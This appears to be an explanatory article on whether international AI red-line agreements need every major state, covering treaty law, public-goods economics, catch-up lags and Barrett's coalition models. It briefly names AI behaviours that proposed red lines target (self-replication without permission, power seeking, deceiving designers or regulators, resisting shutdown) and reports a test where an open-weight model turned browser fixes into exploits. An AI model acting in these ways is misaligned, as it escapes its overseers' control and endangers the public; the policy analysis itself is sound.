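# International red lines for AI: does a binding agreement need every major state?

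## What is an AI red line, and whom would an agreement bind?

An AI red line is a specific prohibition on an AI use or behaviour that states agree on because they consider the risk unacceptable. Proposed examples include bans on letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons and on systems that copy themselves without human permission. Scientists, campaigners and some governments have called for an international agreement on such prohibitions, but none exists so far. Whether one could work depends largely on which states join. Most companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) are based in the United States or China, and either government can stay out under international law.

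An AI red line bans an activity outright, whereas most AI regulation allows the activity on certain conditions. For example, a developer may release a model once it has tested it, documented it and set up a way to report faults. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for an international agreement, describes red lines as bans on things too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". It also calls them the lowest common denominator among states, arguing that rival governments still share an interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders.

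### Limits on use and limits on behaviour

A limit on use restricts what people and organisations may do with a system. The Call's organisers give as examples delegating nuclear launch authority to AI, weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their conduct. A limit on behaviour restricts what the system itself may do, whatever its user wants. Examples are systems that replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, help someone develop weapons of mass destruction, or cannot be shut down at once if their operators lose control of them.

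The same subject can fall under both kinds of limit. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the example of impersonation. A limit on use would forbid people from directing a system to mimic a person, even though the system could produce the voice or video. A limit on behaviour would forbid the system from ever claiming to be human, even when a user orders or tricks it to do so. A ban on use can rely partly on penalties after the event, but a ban on behaviour has to work before release because no fine can repair an irreversible loss of human control.

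The distinction also determines who has to change their conduct. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch covers a state's own armed forces, while a ban on self-replicating systems covers companies and laboratories on its territory, so the state needs legislation, licensing and inspection to enforce it.

Red lines are harder to draft than the examples suggest, because a treaty would have to choose between banning a capability and banning conduct. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, issued in March 2024 by scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a forum for Chinese and Western researchers, proposed five limits. They covered self-replication or self-improvement without human approval, undue power seeking, substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious losses, and deception of designers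 or regulators about any of these. On replication and cyberattacks, the scientists wrote that no system should be *able* to do the thing, which would outlaw a capability that a model might never use, but on power seeking they wrote that no system should *take actions* of that kind. The choice between these wordings affects how many existing models a treaty would catch.

An agreement would also need definitions precise enough to test. The OECD-hosted essay *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* suggests identifying clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable cases, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. This approach suits self-replication fairly well, because copying is an identifiable action with an identifiable result, but it doesn't suit power seeking. One candidate definition in the essay covers any action that leaves a system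 substantially more capable of achieving its goals in future, which might include an agent obtaining more computing power for a harmless task at its user's request.

Even when a red line is well defined, it can be hard to prove that a system will not cross it. The essay would require developers to prove this in advance, but concedes that for many systems built on large language models they "probably" cannot. Engineers cannot trace why these models produce a given output, and people keep finding prompts that get around the safeguards. The essay would set the requirement anyway, as regulators of nuclear power do, and let developers find designs that satisfy it. That position is coherent, but if no current frontier system could pass, a strict behaviour limit would halt much frontier development in every state that joined, and only in those states. The phrase "lowest common denominator" obscures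 this consequence.

### The Global Call and its deadline

Two civil-society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They launched it on 22 September 2025, during the 80th session of the UN General Assembly, with more than 200 prominent individuals and 50 organisations as signatories. The list has since grown to over 300 individuals and 90 organisations, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

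The Call urges governments to reach an agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with the lines operational and robust enforcement in place. In the accompanying questions and answers, the organisers describe a much more modest goal for the same date. Either a General Assembly resolution would welcome a set of red lines and invite negotiations, or a group of willing states would announce the start of treaty talks. Anyone judging whether governments met the deadline has to say which goal they mean.

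The organisers propose a treaty with three pillars: a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification (the technical and legal means by which parties check each other's compliance), and an independent body, set up by the parties, to oversee implementation. Enforcement would have three layers. The treaty would harmonise rules so that companies could not escape them by moving to a laxer jurisdiction. National governments would turn those rules into domestic law, license advanced systems, require safety audits and punish violations. An international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would develop audit methods and check compliance independently. Most of the coercive power would therefore stay with national governments, and the organisers do not explain what would happen if a government declined to use it.

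The organisers endorse no particular red lines and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats, but they report that the same six risk areas came up independently at each of their workshops: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. Agreement among workshop guests is weaker evidence than agreement among delegations instructed by their governments. The two governmental precedents the organisers cite are also weaker than they look, because neither is a treaty. The American and Chinese heads of state agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, and all 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation in 2021 against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance.

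States may not all see the same dangers. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on negotiating the UN's Global Digital Compact, told Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that developing countries had suspected that talk of AI safety was a way to block their access to the technology. She now sees more agreement on safety and risk management, but describes it as very new.

### Where governments stood in December 2026

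Governments had not agreed on a general list of AI red lines or begun negotiating one by the start of December 2026. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, a treaty open for signature since September 2024, sets general duties on human rights but contains no such list.

In the autumn of 2026, governments mostly produced declarations. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement with 22 signatories, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* that the statement is not binding and does not create an agency or specify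 thresholds. Three days later the Global Call's organisers joined others in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), recalling the Global Call's deadline and urging governments to open negotiations on thresholds "now".

On 9 November, nine states and nine companies then signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, clearer accountability and better reporting of incidents. Developers also committed to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training. This comes close to one of the Call's proposed red lines, but it does not ban systems that lack such a mechanism. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA complained the text was too weak.

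At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to "begin discussions" on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks (allAfrica, 2026). According to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, he wanted states to develop the framework over the following year, and the summit was not meant to adopt a treaty or binding rules.

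Governments have made more progress on autonomous weapons than on anything else on the Call's list. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. On 21 November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on particularly inhumane arms, gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop one. The mandate leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). So for this one red line, governments have roughly met the modest version of the Call's deadline, after more than ten years of discussion.

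### From declaration to binding treaty

A political declaration creates no legal duty. A signatory that ignores it may lose reputation or goodwill but breaks no treaty, which is one reason companies can sign alongside presidents. To make binding law, states must first agree to negotiate and choose a forum, which sets the decision rule. The 128 parties to the conventional weapons treaty decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language in November, as the Associated Press reported in *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which codifies the rules for treaties, an international conference can instead adopt a text by a two-thirds vote. Reluctant states then cannot veto the text, though they can still refuse to join the treaty.

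Once negotiators have adopted a text, states sign it. For most major treaties, a state that signs is only indicating that it intends to join. Its one duty in the interim, under article 18 of the Vienna Convention, is not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and that duty ends if the state makes clear that it will not become a party. It agrees to be bound by the treaty's terms when it ratifies, normally after approval at home. In the United States, the president needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify, so the hardest domestic step would come after an American signature on a red-line treaty. States that did not sign in time can usually accede later, which has the same effect as ratifying.

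A treaty enters into force when it reaches its participation threshold, the number or weight of states that must ratify it. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 needed ratification by any forty states. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states, and it has never entered into force because several of them have not ratified it. A treaty binds only the states that have consented to it, which lawyers call parties, and only once it is in force. A state that has not ratified is a non-party, even if it has signed.

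### What a treaty can do to outsiders

Under article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a non-party without its consent. An obligation arises only if the parties intend it and the non-party expressly accepts it in writing (article 35), but the law presumes consent to a right unless the non-party indicates otherwise (article 36). For example, if a red-line treaty offered every country early warning of dangerous AI incidents and banned self-replicating systems, a non-party that stayed silent could receive the warnings without being bound by the ban. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, but it treats many of its provisions as customary law, and nobody seriously disputes the rule in article 34.

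The main qualification is that Article 38 allows a treaty rule to bind outsiders if it becomes customary international law, meaning that states generally follow it out of a sense of legal duty. Custom usually takes time to form, and a state that persistently objects during that time is generally not bound. A hold-out, meaning a state that could cross a red line but stays outside the agreement, would presumably object from the start.

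Parties can still impose market-access conditions on their own territory. These require a firm or its home state to meet a standard before the firm's products may be sold or used there. The EU's AI Act already applies to providers from outside the Union that sell into it. Such a rule legally binds the firm that wants to sell, but not its home state. It can still have an extraterritorial effect, meaning that it influences conduct outside the borders of the state that made it, because a developer may prefer making one compliant product to making two versions or losing the market.

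Several proposals use this mechanism. The IDAIS scientists wanted access to global markets to depend on whether an international audit finds that a country's domestic regulation meets global standards. This is a form of jurisdictional certification, in which an international body assesses the state rather than individual firms. allAfrica reported that at the Barbados summit, President Macron of France argued that acceptance of the Paris principles should be a condition of market access, and that Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados wanted buyers to have the power to cut off a model in an emergency as "a condition of the sale". However, market rules mainly affect products that someone wants to sell. They have much less effect on a model that a company trains and uses only inside its own laboratory, and hardly any on one that a foreign army builds for itself.

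### Three questions about participation

People who argue over whether a red-line treaty "needs" the major powers are often answering different questions: how many states must join for the treaty to take effect, how many for it to reduce the risk, and how many for it to last.

Drafters choose the participation threshold, the number of states that must join before a treaty takes effect, and they can set it as low as they like. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the Mine Ban Treaty and the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons as proof that middle powers (states with economic or diplomatic weight other than the United States and China) can produce binding agreements when the largest military powers refuse to join. The two treaties do prove that, but they do not show that a ban changes what the absent powers do.

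How much a treaty reduces the risk depends less on how many states join than on whether the states able to cross the line do. Suppose forty countries with no frontier developers ratify a ban on self-replicating AI systems and bring it into force. The ban would be valid law, but no frontier laboratory would have to change its plans unless the parties put some pressure on outsiders. A treaty between only the United States and China would cover most of the companies able to build such a system.

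Whether a treaty lasts depends on its members' incentives after they join. Arms-control treaties commonly let a party withdraw (the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice), and a government might well do so if companies in a state outside the treaty were catching up with its own, or if it believed another party was cheating. An agreement between two states might cut the risk sharply in its first year but no longer be enough by the fifth, once developers elsewhere had learned to build the same systems.

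## Which red lines fail if one capable state stays outside?

How much a hold-out harms everyone else depends on the red line. People in other countries lose very little if one government refuses to ban social scoring. But if that government allows a laboratory to build a system that nobody can control, bans in all the other countries may not protect anyone.

### Weakest links, total effort and mutual restraint

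A public good, such as freedom from a contagious disease, benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to provide it. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount available was the sum of everyone's contributions. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Jack Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that it can also equal the largest contribution, or the smallest, just as a chain is only as strong as its weakest link.

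Suppose nine of ten states take full precautions against a risk and the tenth takes none. If every state's precautions add equally to the total, the world gets nine-tenths of the available safety. But if the risk to everyone depends on the least careful state, the world gets none, and this is called a weakest-link risk. In a third case, only the largest contribution counts. This case matters for research, since one team's method for controlling advanced AI could serve the whole world, but it has little bearing on prohibitions.

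Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, applied these ideas to states in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest link, since eradication fails if even one country does not eliminate it. Limiting climate change depends on total effort, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever country emits it.

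In his later book *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett added a category for mutual restraint, in which countries provide the good by not doing something. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, reproduces his table, whose examples include bans on nuclear testing and the non-use of nuclear weapons. If one country tests a nuclear weapon, everyone else's restraint still has value, but that country's rivals have a reason to start testing again. Which states stay outside an agreement can therefore matter more than how many do.

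AI red lines need one more category, for harms that a state can largely keep out of its own territory. A state that bans social scoring, for example, protects its own residents whatever its neighbours do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, argues for international agreements partly because states cannot contain AI harms within their borders, which is true of an engineered virus but not of social scoring.

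### Eight red lines compared

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists the following eight prohibitions among its examples but does not sort them by which states would need to join each one.

| Red line | What success depends on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Each state's own ban | A foreign scheme mainly rates that country's own residents. |
| Undisclosed impersonation of humans | Mostly each state's own ban | A state can require disclosure from services on its territory, but fraudsters abroad can still contact its residents. |
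| Sexual images of children | Total effort | Offenders share images across borders, and each country that enforces a ban removes some of the producers and hosts. |
| Autonomous weapons | Mutual restraint | A hold-out's weapons mainly threaten its rivals, which then have a reason to build their own. |
| AI in nuclear command | Mutual restraint among nuclear-armed states | Only nine states have nuclear weapons, but a mistaken launch by any of them could harm everyone. |
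| Uncontrolled cyber agents | Mixed: total effort and weakest link | One release can reach networks everywhere, but more attackers do more damage and defenders can repair some of it. |
| Help with biological weapons | Mostly weakest link | A disease released in one country can spread to all the others. |
| Loss of control over self-improving systems | Weakest link, but disputed | If one system could overpower everyone, its country of origin would make no difference. |

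For social scoring, the classification covers only the effects on people outside the hold-out state. People who live there get no protection, though they may need it most. A treaty might still help them by making the practice less respectable.

Nuclear command is the clearest case in which a long list of parties would add little. A state without nuclear weapons has no launch decision to hand to an AI system, so its ratification would be mostly symbolic. Agreement among the nine nuclear-armed states would cover the whole problem. The 2024 statement by the United States and China covers two of them but is not binding.

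Autonomous weapons are harder to classify. A ban among states that don't expect to fight each other would be easy to keep and would change little. A state that borders a hostile hold-out would put itself at a significant military disadvantage by joining. But if cheap autonomous weapons spread to militias and criminals, total effort would matter too, because each additional state that stopped making them would reduce the supply.

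The Global Call's proposed limit on cyber agents covers mass scams that a novice could run, autonomous attacks on well-defended infrastructure, and the discovery of software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. Scams do more harm as the number of scammers grows, so a ban in most countries would help. But shutting down a power grid would take only one attacker, and a hold-out state's AI agent could do it from abroad.

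Barrett classed defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good. He concluded that governments will tend to spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines, because each country gets only a fraction of the worldwide benefit of its own prevention and cannot rely on others to stop an attack. AI assistance fits this pattern imperfectly, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can restrict some of these at home. A model from a state outside the agreement would therefore raise the risk everywhere, but it would not by itself determine whether an attack succeeds.

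Barrett warned that treaties may be the wrong instrument for weakest-link problems, because solving them requires every state to take part. A table reproduced by AI Impacts lists consensus decisions, customary law and UN Security Council resolutions as the instruments for these problems. A Security Council resolution can bind states that never agreed to it. But the United States and China, the two states that matter most for frontier AI, can each veto one, so a resolution could bind a smaller hold-out but not either of them.

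Getting every capable state to sign would not be enough. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, notes that a country might sign a safety agreement and secretly continue development through classified programmes or private companies. Where a single state could cause the harm, a signatory that cheats is as dangerous as a state that never signed.

Hirshleifer showed that people should shirk less on weakest-link goods, where the smallest contribution sets the level everyone gets, because anyone who shirks also gets less. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed this prediction in laboratory experiments. The result is less reassuring for AI, because it depends on each participant knowing that its own lapse would hurt it, and a government that trusts its laboratories to control a self-improving system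 does not believe it is the weak link.

### How open-weight release spreads one state's decision

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. After publishing the parameters, a developer cannot recall the copies, and users can retrain them to remove the safeguards. A release that is lawful in one country therefore makes the model available in every country.

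Open-weight release makes some harms much harder for a state to keep out. A state can order a commercial chatbot service to tell users that they are talking to a machine, but it has no service provider to regulate when someone runs a downloaded model on a private computer to commit fraud or make sexual images of children. The effect is worse for biological weapons, since one release by a company in a state outside the agreement could help small groups inside every state that joined.

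The Indian Express opinion article *AI global governance needs China to sign on* points out that Chinese open-weight models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America. Rules that cover only Western developers would not reach these models. The article concludes that no regime for the most capable systems can succeed without China. That is plausible for red lines that an open-weight model could cross, but it goes too far for social scoring.

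Recent tests show how close these models are to the more dangerous red lines. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, describes a test from October 2026. Researchers gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, some security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim.

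Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In August 2025, it had found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

These lags give a rough timetable for any red line set at a fixed level of capability. If a closed model reached a dangerous level of cyber skill in January, an open-weight model would reach it by about August, and by the following January something similar might run on a home computer. Developers could break this pattern by keeping their most dangerous models closed. A treaty could require this of developers in the states that join, but for a weakest-link risk the hold-outs would also have to agree.

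### How much time would a halt buy?

Suppose an American laboratory would cross a red line in twelve months, and the best Chinese laboratory is seven months behind. If only the United States halts, the Chinese laboratory crosses the line in nineteen months, so the halt delays the crossing by seven months. Halting earlier does not lengthen the delay, which equals the follower's lag as long as the follower keeps up its pace.

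Epoch AI estimates this lag with an index that combines many tests of AI capability. By that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 found a smaller gap. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026), the index found that the performance gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March. A lead of a few per cent on a test can still take months to close, so these numbers conflict less than they seem to. But the index also found that the two countries had swapped the lead several times since early 2025, which contradicts Epoch AI's finding. If Stanford is right, an American halt would gain almost no time.

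Open-weight models are about as close. Since January 2026 they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on the index, according to Epoch AI. Its estimate in October 2025 was three months. However, this kind of lag only measures how much earlier a closed model reached the same score. On a different index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that an open-weight model with a score of 51 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model had reached 60.

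The value of a halt depends on how long a follower would take to reach the point where the leader stopped. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, closing a gap of eight points would take about seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12), not four. It may take even longer, because *How far behind are open models*, which compared public tests with private ones, suggests that the public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

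Most of these estimates put the delay at six months to a year if the leader halts alone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate about six months in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. However, once the leader stops, the follower might slow down because it would no longer have newer American models to learn from, or it might speed up by hiring researchers who lost their jobs because of the halt.

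If the United States and China both halted but did nothing about other countries, Scher and colleagues expect the next developer to catch up in "a couple of years". That is a rough estimate and may be too high. A third country could build on the last open-weight models that Chinese companies had published. It would mainly lack advanced chips and the data centres to run them.

Data centres can be built quickly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a non-party that has fallen well behind and then obtains enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit. The fastest plan for a gigawatt data centre allows twelve months, and developers have completed one frontier facility in about four. Finke therefore recommends letting parties withdraw on four months' notice, so they can resume development before the outsider overtakes them. This clause might reassure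 a government nervous about joining, but it also means that one well-equipped hold-out could end the agreement.

The value of a delay depends on the danger. Seven months would help software companies repair flaws that a new model had exposed, and two years might be enough to build up stocks of vaccines and protective equipment. But Scher and colleagues think making superintelligence safe could take decades, and by their estimates, a halt by the two leading countries alone would provide far less time than that.

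### One uncontrolled system or many

The sharpest disagreement about partial treaties concerns what a single uncontrolled system could do. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, the research group behind the proposal by Scher and colleagues, believes that a misaligned superintelligence (a system far more capable than people, with goals that conflict with theirs) would probably kill everyone. On this view, a treaty that covers nine of the ten capable states only postpones the disaster, because one reckless project outside it is enough to make every party's sacrifice useless. It could also leave the most careless developer in the lead, because the careful ones would have stopped. The team still wants to begin with a partial coalition, but only because it thinks members could use their control of chips and other pressure to hold outsiders back.

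Partial treaties look much better if harm grows with the number of dangerous systems, as it probably does for scams and many cyberattacks. If the parties accounted for 80% of the harm and fully enforced their ban, total harm would fall by 80%, unless some of the banned activity moved to states outside the treaty. Barrett describes the same problem in pollution control, where limits in one group of countries push dirty industries into others. Even if a quarter of the banned activity moved, total harm would still fall by 60%.

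How much a treaty reduces risk without one major state depends partly on how dangerous each project is. If ten uncontrolled projects each had an independent 2% chance per year of causing an irreversible catastrophe, the combined risk would be about 18% a year. A treaty that stopped nine of them would cut the risk to 2% a year, although the remaining project would still carry a risk of about 18% over ten years. If each project instead had a 90% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, stopping nine would reduce the yearly risk only from almost 100% to 90%. Two governments could therefore agree on who is ahead and by how much, but disagree about whether a treaty without one major state is worth signing. The calculation treats all ten projects as equally dangerous, which makes a partial treaty look better than it is if the remaining project is the most capable or the least careful.

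## Why would states join rather than let others bear the cost?

A state can stay outside a treaty and still be safer because of other states' restraint, which economists call free riding. This is tempting whenever a state would lose more by keeping a ban than it alone would gain. A government that banned a profitable kind of AI system would give up income and perhaps a military advantage, while most of the extra safety would go to people in other countries.

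No higher authority can force a state to join a treaty or keep to it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) therefore looked for agreements that last because each member does better by staying than by leaving.

### Barrett's model of a self-enforcing agreement

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) models identical states that each choose whether to restrain themselves. In the simplest version, restraint costs a state c and gives every state, including itself, a benefit b. Because b is smaller than c, no state gains by restraining itself alone. But if N states all restrain themselves, they all gain as long as N times b is larger than c.

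Suppose there are ten states, b is 1 and c is 3.5. If all ten restrain themselves, each gets 10 − 3.5 = 6.5, and if none does, each gets nothing. But a state that left the group would get 9 instead of 6.5, because the other nine would still be restraining themselves and it would no longer lose 3.5 by doing the same.

Barrett argues that nobody would believe the other nine if they threatened to abandon restraint should one state quit. They would still be getting 9 − 3.5 = 5.5 each, and they would have to give that up to punish a single state. Members of a larger group lose more by carrying out such a threat, so they are more likely to overlook the defection or renegotiate.

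A group of four can credibly threaten to stop if a member leaves. Each member gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. If one leaves, the other three would get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 by continuing, so they stop, and the state that left gets nothing. So no member wants to leave. No outsider wants to join either, because it already gets 4 for free and would get only 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 as the fifth member. In general, the size of the stable coalition is c/b rounded up to a whole number, which here means rounding 3.5 up to four.

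The number of states does not affect this result. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) give an example with a cost of 5 and a benefit of 2, in which three states form the agreement however many others there are. In the ten-state example, the six outsiders each get eight times as much as a member, and all ten together get 26 out of a possible 65.

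Barrett also found that treaties attract the most members when they achieve the least. If restraint cost each state 9.5 instead of 3.5, all ten would join, but each would gain only 0.5. If it cost 1.5, only two would join, and the ten states together would gain 17 out of a possible 85. A ban that nearly every government ratifies quickly may therefore change little.

Political scientists disagree about whether treaties need penalties. Some point out that states usually keep their treaty promises without being threatened. Others reply that states keep them because the treaties require little sacrifice. Barrett tested the optimistic view by assuming that every state keeps all its promises. The coalitions in his model stayed just as small, because states were still free not to promise anything.

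Barrett concludes that a treaty able to deter states from leaving can also deter them from cheating, because a member that cheats will at worst act as it would outside the treaty. This holds only if the other members detect the cheating, since a state that secretly trains a banned system avoids the penalties faced by one that openly stays out.

### How penalties and participation thresholds enlarge a coalition

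Members can penalize states that stay outside. Suppose each member imposes a loss t on each outsider, for example by restricting trade with it. With k members, an outsider loses tk in total. By joining, it would lose c but gain b from its own restraint, so it joins when tk is greater than c − b. In the ten-state example, c − b is 2.5, so if t is 0.5, the penalties are large enough only when there are at least six members.

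| Members already in | Outsider's payoff if it stays out | Its payoff if it joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

Once six states have joined, each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest, until all ten belong and none is penalized. Reaching six is difficult because the first state to join would give up 3.5 to gain 1, so each state would rather wait.

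A participation threshold of six solves the free-rider problem, because no state has to restrain itself until six have ratified. Once five have ratified, a sixth state raises its payoff from 0 to 2.5 by ratifying. It would not do better by letting another state go sixth, since it would then get 3 by staying out and 3.5 by joining.

Drafters can set the threshold too low or too high. If the treaty took effect with four members, the other states would rather accept the penalties than join, and the treaty would stop growing. If it required all ten, any one state could block it, as has happened with the nuclear test-ban treaty, which 44 named states must ratify.

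Barrett and Dannenberg tested the mechanism in a laboratory game where players could make free trade conditional on contributing to a shared good. In one version, a single player's vote was enough to link the two issues for everyone. In the other, the link took effect only if the number of votes for it passed the tipping point. Groups tried to link the issues more often under the first rule, but they succeeded more often and earned more overall under the second. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer similarly combined trade penalties with a participation threshold.

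Rewards reserved for members can encourage states to join, just as penalties can. If membership in the ten-state example brought an extra benefit worth 1, outsiders would begin to join once four states were in, instead of six. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, along with technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries. The team worries particularly about smaller states, for which the cost of monitoring outsiders would be large relative to their economies. It expects the United States and China to pay for most of the early monitoring, so its plan for attracting smaller states depends on those two joining first.

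### What changes under less convenient assumptions

The example assumes that members lose nothing by imposing penalties. But a country that stops selling chips to an outsider loses the revenue, and one that bans a foreign AI service loses the use of it. If a member lost 0.2 for each penalty it imposed, outsiders would begin to join only once seven states were in. If outsiders also retaliated, the tipping point could rise further. Retaliation as strong as the original penalties would by itself raise it to eight. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that a promise not to retaliate would be credible, because fear of retaliation normally stops countries from imposing tariffs on each other.

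States also differ in size. Suppose two of the ten account for 3 units of safety each and the other eight for only 0.5 each. With a threshold of six states, six small ones could bring the treaty into force, but each would gain 3 units of safety and give up 3.5, leaving it worse off than with no treaty. A threshold based on a share of computing power or economic output prevents this, because the treaty cannot take effect until the large states have joined.

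Finally, the model adds up each state's restraint, which does not fit weakest-link risks. Suppose instead that every state gets 10 if all ten restrain themselves and nothing if even one does not. No state can then free ride, because none is safe until all join. A state that expects the others to restrain themselves will do the same, for a net gain of 6.5, but if it is wrong about any of them, it loses 3.5.

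The obstacle is then distrust rather than selfishness, because restraint is worthwhile for a state only if the chance that all nine others hold back exceeds 35%. If each is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the rest, the chance that all nine do is about 39%, which is barely enough. At 85% each, it falls to 23%, and a cautious government would keep developing. A participation threshold would protect such a government only if the treaty took effect once every capable state had joined, which would let any one of them block it. A government that does not believe in the danger has no reason of its own to join, so penalties or rewards would have to fully offset what it would lose by holding back.

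### Climate clubs

Most work on penalising outsiders concerns climate change. Barrett and Dannenberg quote President Macron telling the UN in 2018 that countries should sign no more trade agreements with powers that do not respect the Paris Agreement. He made a similar argument about AI at the Barbados summit.

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus simulated what such penalties could achieve. Members of his club agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and tested 44 combinations of four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a tonne, and eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10%. For each combination, he searched for a set of members that no region or group of regions would want to change.

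Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At the two lowest prices, tariffs of 2% or 3% were enough to bring in every region. At $50, a 5% tariff secured more than 90% of the possible gains. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff.

Nordhaus estimates that, with a carbon price of $25 and a climate club that already includes all the other rich countries, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside if the club charged no tariff. With a 4% tariff, it would be $44.1 billion a year better off inside, mostly because members gain from charging tariffs and outsiders lose from paying them.

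The poor result at $100 matters most for AI. A higher carbon price steeply raises the cost of membership but not the cost of the tariff, so at medium tariff rates most regions chose to pay the tariff rather than join a club that demanded $100. The average carbon price worldwide was therefore lower than with a club that demanded $50. Using another model, Bourany (2024) similarly finds that a club can take in more countries only by lowering its carbon tax.

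A government that gives up social scoring loses little, so modest penalties might persuade it to join. A government asked to give up self-improving AI may believe it would lose a decisive military and economic lead, and a tariff of a few per cent would do little to persuade it. Negotiators might attract more states by narrowing a ban, for instance to systems that copy themselves without authorisation rather than all systems that can copy themselves. But a narrower ban might leave out some of the dangerous cases.

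Later research partly supports Nordhaus. Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, estimates that a climate club could achieve 33% to 68% of the global optimum, while border taxes on the carbon in imported goods would achieve only 3.4%. Such taxes apply to particular products, whereas a club penalises the country for staying outside. By analogy, testing each imported AI product may put far less pressure on a foreign government than making its firms' market access depend on whether the state has joined.

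Nordhaus generously assumed that countries would first amend trade law to forbid retaliation, and that tariffs would benefit the members that charged them. He conceded that sanctions usually hurt both sides, and cutting off chip sales looks more like an ordinary sanction than like his tariff. He also left out any point beyond which damage suddenly becomes catastrophic, and noted that such a point would raise different problems.

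### Experiments with a catastrophic danger point

If every state knows exactly where the danger point lies, the prospect of catastrophe can act as a penalty, because each state can see that its own lapse would bring disaster on itself as well as everyone else. In *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, Barrett (2012) showed that treaties can then coordinate states easily, provided that avoiding the disaster is worth much more than it costs. But he found that coordination typically collapses when nobody knows where the danger point is.

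*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 chips to the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each of the ten players €0.05. If the group's total fell short of the danger point, every player lost an average of €15. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

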